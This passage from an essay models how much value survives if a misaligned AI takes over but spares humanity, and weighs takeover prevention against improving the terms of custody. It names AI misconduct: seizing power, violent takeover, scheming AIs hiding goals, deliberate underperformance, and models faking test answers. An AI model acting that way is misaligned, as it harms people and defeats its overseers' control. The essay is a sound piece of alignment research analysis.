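One response is to ignore any chance below some cutoff. But it is hard to say where the cutoff should be, and the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If people had a thousand separate routes to regaining control, each with a one-in-10-million chance of working, a one-in-a-million cutoff would exclude every route, even though together they offered about a one-in-10,000 chance.

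*Democratising Risk* argues that a leading approach to existential risk relies on expected values that are hard to justify under this kind of uncertainty. The criticism is strongest when the probability isn't based on any mechanism. An estimate based on a known weakness in the AI's security would deserve more trust than a figure of one in a million chosen only because it seems small enough.

Extinction may also leave some chance of a better future. An AI that had killed everyone might later revive humanity from stored genomes and hand over control. The AI might also fail, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that another species could develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth has left. Sparing people therefore adds to R roughly the difference between the chance of a good future if they live and the chance if they die. That difference could be negative, because an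 AI guarding living humans might stay more alert than one with no humans left to threaten it. If sparing people reduced the chance of a good future from two in a million to one in a million, R for custody on Earth would be about −10⁻⁶ under linear value.

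## What do the factors come to when combined?

The simplest way to combine the factors is to multiply them. Let v be what the survivors' share would be worth if they lived as well and for as long as free people. Let q be the quality of their lives, and D the fraction of the human-controlled future's length for which protection lasts. If p is the recovery chance, and y is the fraction of what was at stake that recovery would restore, then

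R = (1 − p)vqD + py.

For example, if v is 0.5, q is 0.8 and D is 0.5, custody with no chance of recovery has an R of 0.2. A 10% chance of regaining everything would raise R to 0.28.

### When does multiplying go wrong?

If lives in custody are bad enough to make q negative, a larger share or longer protection lowers R. With v and D at 0.5 and q at −0.5, R is −0.125 before any recovery, and doubling D lowers it to −0.25. The result makes no sense if v and q are both negative. On the logarithmic scale with its zero at today's energy use, v for a shelter is −0.04, so misery inside the shelter would make R positive.

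The factors also tend to rise and fall together, because an AI that cares more about people would probably give them more, treat them better and protect them for longer. Suppose half of the AIs that spare humanity are attentive, with v at 0.8, q at 0.9 and D at 0.9. The other half barely care, with v at 0.1, q at 0.3 and D at 0.1. R is 0.648 under an attentive AI and 0.003 under one that barely cares, so the average R is about 0.33. Averaging each factor first gives 0.45, 0.6 and 0.5, and their product is only 0.135.

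Multiplying the average factors can also overestimate R. An AI fixated on humans might devote a great deal to them but treat them horribly. Suppose half of the AIs are like this (v = 0.8, q = −0.5, D = 0.9) and half are considerate but stingy (v = 0.1, q = 0.9, D = 0.9). The average R is −0.14, but the product of the averages is +0.08. The safe method is to work out R for each kind of AI and then average the results.

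The motives for sparing people are linked too. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gives a 35% chance that an AI would care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of its resources on keeping people alive. He gives a 75% chance that trade would give it a motive, provided it cares about such trade and nobody offers it more for something else. Setting those conditions aside, the chance of at least one motive would be 84% if the two were independent. But Greenblatt agrees they are correlated. He would think both less likely if he learned that humans, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans. If the AI never cared in cases where trade failed to give it a motive, the chance of at least one would be 75%.

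### Four kinds of custody

The next table lists assumptions for four scenarios. The 35% death toll comes from Greenblatt's notes, and the holdings come from the earlier comparison of shares. The rest are illustrative guesses.

| Assumed input | Sealed shelter | Earth left alone | Gift of four galaxies | Altered population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power that people hold | 8 × 10¹¹ W | Earth's sunlight | A billionth of everything | Earth's sunlight |
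| Deaths in the takeover | 50% | 35% | 10% | 35% |
| Quality of life | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Chance that protection is stable | 25% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of regaining everything | One in a billion | One in a million | One in a million | One in a trillion |

In the last scenario, the AI rewires the survivors to be content, and they lose friendship, knowledge and achievement, which gives a quality of 0.25 on the objective list used earlier. The yearly hazard rate is one in a billion under stable protection and 1% under unstable protection. We assume that human control would last a billion years and that people now alive would live for 1,000 years under it. We also assume that the AI shares the medicine needed to live that long, and that the AIs' own activities are worth nothing. The logarithmic row uses the version of the scale on which extinction scores zero. We count the takeover's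 death toll only in the person-affecting row, since the population could grow back.

| R for each view | Sealed shelter | Earth left alone | Gift of four galaxies | Altered population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, without recovery | 5 × 10⁻³⁷ | 3 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻³² |
| Linear, with recovery | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| Logarithmic | 0.00005 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.009 |
| Person-affecting | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

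On the linear view, the chance of recovery determines the answer in all four scenarios. Even when the AI gives people four galaxies, a one-in-a-million chance of regaining everything is worth nearly 2,000 times as much as the gift. The gift would be worth more only if that chance were below about one in two billion.

On the logarithmic view, the recovery chance hardly matters. The result for the shelter depends mainly on where the scale starts, and R would be about 0.02 if it started at 100 watts. For Earth and the four galaxies, the most important input is the chance of stable protection. If that were 1%, R would fall from 0.03 to 0.0007 for Earth and from 0.40 to 0.004 for the galaxies. For the altered population, the most important input is quality. A hedonist who thought the altered lives were as good as free ones would put R at 0.04, while someone who thought degradation made them worse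 than nothing would put it below zero.

On the person-affecting view, medicine makes the biggest difference to R in the Earth and four-galaxy cases. If the AI didn't share it and people lived another 40 years at most, R would fall from 0.32 to 0.02 on Earth and from 0.78 to 0.03 with four galaxies. In the shelter, quality matters more, and R rises from −0.10 to 0.15 as quality rises from −0.6 to 0.9. For the altered population, R is 0 if rewiring people amounts to killing them, as it does under Greenblatt's rule. If the survivors are still the same people, a hedonist could put R at 0.36.

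### Is it better to prevent takeover or improve what follows?

Let t be the chance of takeover and s the chance that the AIs spare humanity if it happens. On the scale used for R, the expected value of the future is

(1 − t) + tsR.

Lowering t by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (1 − sR). Raising s by one percentage point adds 0.01 × tR, and raising R by 0.01 adds 0.01 × ts.

To compare these, set t at 0.3, purely as an illustration, and s at 0.75, Greenblatt's chance that humanity avoids extinction after a takeover.

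| R | Gain from one point less takeover | Gain from one point more sparing | How many times as valuable prevention is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0055 | 0.0018 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.00925 | 0.0003 | 31 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | Over 3 billion |

The comparison also depends on t. A summary of Greenblatt (2025) gives takeover risks from 7%, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, to 75%, with almost no dedicated effort. If R is 0.1, prevention is worth 132 times as much per point as sparing when t is 7%, and 12 times as much when t is 75%. If R is 0.6 and t is 75%, it is worth only 1.2 times as much. Someone who thinks takeover is likely and custody would be fairly good should therefore consider both prevention and sparing.

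One point of prevention may cost far more than one point of sparing. With t back at 0.3 and R at 0.1, money would be better spent on sparing if a point of it cost less than 1/31 as much as a point of prevention. With R at 10⁻⁹, prevention would be the better use of money at any realistic difference in cost.

Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025) roughly estimates what one ambitious attempt at prevention might achieve. Suppose a leading AI company promised 10% of its equity as payment to AIs that helped humans. Finnveden guesses that this would persuade a given AI to cooperate 15% of the time, and halves that because other AIs might have cooperated anyway. Cooperation would lower the chance of takeover by about 17 percentage points. He then multiplies by 20%, his chance that AIs often hide preferences their makers didn't intend, and by 55%, because people might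 have discovered the problem without the promise. The result is a reduction of 0.14 percentage points in the chance of takeover, though he warns against taking the numbers at face value. With R at 0.1, an effort to increase sparing would need to raise s by 4.3 percentage points to do as much good. Raising R to 0.106 would have the same benefit.

Raising R by 0.01 adds 0.00225 whatever R is, which is more than raising s by 0.01 adds whenever R is less than s. How hard it is to raise R by 0.01 depends on the value function. If value is linear and people live as well and as long as they would under human control, it requires giving them another 40 million galaxies. On the logarithmic scale, it requires roughly doubling what they have. On that scale, if an AI that was going to leave people only Earth gave them the Sun as well, R in the Earth scenario would rise from 0.03 to 0.11. That would be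 worth as much as lowering the chance of takeover from 30% to about 28%, whereas on the linear view it would be worth almost nothing.

The formula can also mislead if R differs between AIs. Each extra case of sparing adds only the value of custody in that case, and the AIs that come closest to letting people die may also treat them worst. Suppose s rises from 75% to 80%, but R is −0.1 in the new cases instead of the usual 0.1. More people would live, but the expected value of the future would fall.

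MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use a related model. They multiply the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century by the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and argue that improving the second factor deserves about as much priority as improving the first. Custody with an R of 10⁻⁶ is a near-total loss, so their model can safely treat it as worthless. If t is 0.3 and s is 0.75, custody with an R of 0.6 would contribute 0.135 to the total, and it would count as a poor form of survival.

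### Could people improve the terms of custody in advance?

An AI can keep humanity alive on very different terms, so making it more likely to spare people may not raise R much. Readers of the Redwood Research notes give trade as an example. Some buyers might want humans to live freely with a star of their own, while others might prefer a pristine stored copy or a pleasant zoo designed partly for some other purpose. One reader argues that storing people as data would let the AI sell to the widest range of buyers, since it could rebuild the solar system for any who wanted it. Greenblatt thinks it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people would consider almost as bad as death, but even if he is right, that would rule out only the worst terms.

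Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), also by Finnveden, lists backup plans in case nobody can make AIs safe. One aim is for a misaligned AI to give humans a "small utopia" while it uses most of the universe for its own ends.

Some of the traits Finnveden would like such an AI to have affect q most directly. An AI without spite wouldn't try to frustrate what people want, and one that wanted humans to get what they themselves want would have a reason to ask them. Other traits, such as gaining less from each extra galaxy, affect the share. He also mentions that an AI with a sense of justice might treat people better if they had taken its welfare seriously.

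He also discusses surrogate goals as a way to reduce the harm from threats. A party that others might threaten adopts an extra goal that it cares about as much as its real ones, so that threats target the extra goal. If the human-friendly aliens or distant traders in Greenblatt's account did this, an AI trying to extort something from them might threaten the surrogate goal instead of torturing humans. Finnveden suggests testing whether language models can adopt such goals and keep them when they modify themselves.

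To produce the other traits, researchers would study how training shapes a model's personality. For example, it seems plausible that AIs trained only on games where one side's gain is the other's loss would become more spiteful, and researchers could compare them with AIs that had also played cooperative games. The main difficulty is that these traits would have to last after humans lost control of the AI, a situation nobody can reproduce. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) might fix only the cases researchers can test. As a last resort, a developer could train several models and deploy the one with the best results, but the models might realise what the tests were for and fake their answers.

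Soares's objection that lasting concern for people is almost as hard to produce as full alignment also applies here. But Finnveden suggests that *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, may be especially unnatural and hard to produce, so developers might fail at that and still prevent spite. He thinks any of these backup plans would be much worse than successful alignment.

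### Would deals with AIs help?

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes bargaining with AIs that hide misaligned goals but are still too weak to be sure they could take over. The hope is that they would help prevent takeover by more dangerous AIs built later. Developers might get evidence that an AI is misaligned, or honest work from one that has been deliberately underperforming. Under Greenblatt's definition, an AI that gains power through a deal and keeps its side of it hasn't taken over, so these deals mainly lower t.

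In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill suggests training AIs to be averse to risk so that they would accept smaller payments not to seize power. An AI that valued money linearly and had a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars would want at least $500 trillion not to try. A risk-averse AI might accept much less. Risk aversion could also raise R if the AI took over anyway, because giving people a few galaxies would matter less to it.

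Finnveden considers a harder case, in which several AIs act as one and value resources linearly. Humans offer them half of everything. The AIs might think there was only a 50% chance that humans would keep their word, and halve that because they couldn't trust the evidence, so the offer would be worth 12.5% of everything to them. That might be enough to deter a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. Finnveden says he would hesitate to make this offer. On the linear view he is right to hesitate, because humans would keep only half the value if they made the offer and honored it, but could expect about 90% if they made no offer. On the logarithmic view, giving up half the universe loses less than 1% of its value, so the offer is clearly worth making.

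*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sets out why such deals might fail. A company can't commit future generations to handing over galaxies. An AI has no legal right to hold property, so people could take its payment back. Its developers also control its environment, and it may suspect the offer is a test. The post suggests relying on payments that humans can make quickly and irreversibly and that the AI can check.

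Deals could also make custody worse. According to the taxonomy, an early AI might have worse values than the AIs that would otherwise have taken over later. A deal that gave real power to a would-be sadistic dictator could reduce the overall chance of takeover and still lower the expected value of the future. The post's guess is that early AIs are more likely to have the better values, because current models seem fairly human-like and broadly decent.

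Little research has tested what AIs would accept. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. They let Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, object to tasks, and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to Fish did. The article also warns that paying AIs for proof of past scheming could encourage them to scheme and keep evidence of it.

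People couldn't enforce an AI's promises after a takeover, so shaping its values is a more direct way to raise R than making deals. But it is the method with the least evidence that it would work.

### Does the death toll change what people should do?

Greenblatt says the odds of extinction shouldn't much change what people do, and he takes the same view of the number of deaths. In the Redwood Research notes, he says he thinks that on typical worldviews it matters little for action whether a takeover kills 25% of people in expectation or 90%. Some readers who find his odds of survival far too optimistic agree that the answer rarely affects decisions.

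The formula supports him when R is low. Suppose the chance that the AI spares humanity rises from 10% to 90%. If R is 0.1, the value of preventing one percentage point of takeover risk falls only from 0.0099 to 0.0091. If R is 10⁻⁶, the value hardly changes.

If R is 0.6, the same change in s roughly halves the value of prevention, from 0.0094 to 0.0046. Prevention is still worth more per point than sparing, so somebody choosing between those two might not change their plans. But other decisions could change. Suppose that waiting ten years to build a powerful AI would cut the chance of takeover from 30% to 20%, but 8% of people now alive would die first and miss its benefits. On a person-affecting view with R at 0.6, we can compare the options like this:

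| Chance of extinction after takeover | Value of building now | Value of waiting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Waiting is better if extinction is likely, and building now is slightly better if it isn't. Greenblatt finds it unclear whether faster AI would be good for people alive today, partly because the answer depends on how one compares violent deaths with deaths from old age. His claim therefore holds for people who care mostly about the far future, but is much weaker for those who care mostly about people alive today.

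The same is true of efforts to make a takeover less violent. If 10% of people died instead of 35% in the Earth scenario, R would rise from 0.32 to 0.45 on the person-affecting view. That would add as much value as cutting the chance of takeover from 30% to about 26%, but it would add none on the linear view. Greenblatt suggests making negotiation more likely, perhaps by keeping it secret or committing in advance to give AIs a large share of control. He also notes that an AI might refuse because it could lose the advantage of a surprise attack by opening talks.
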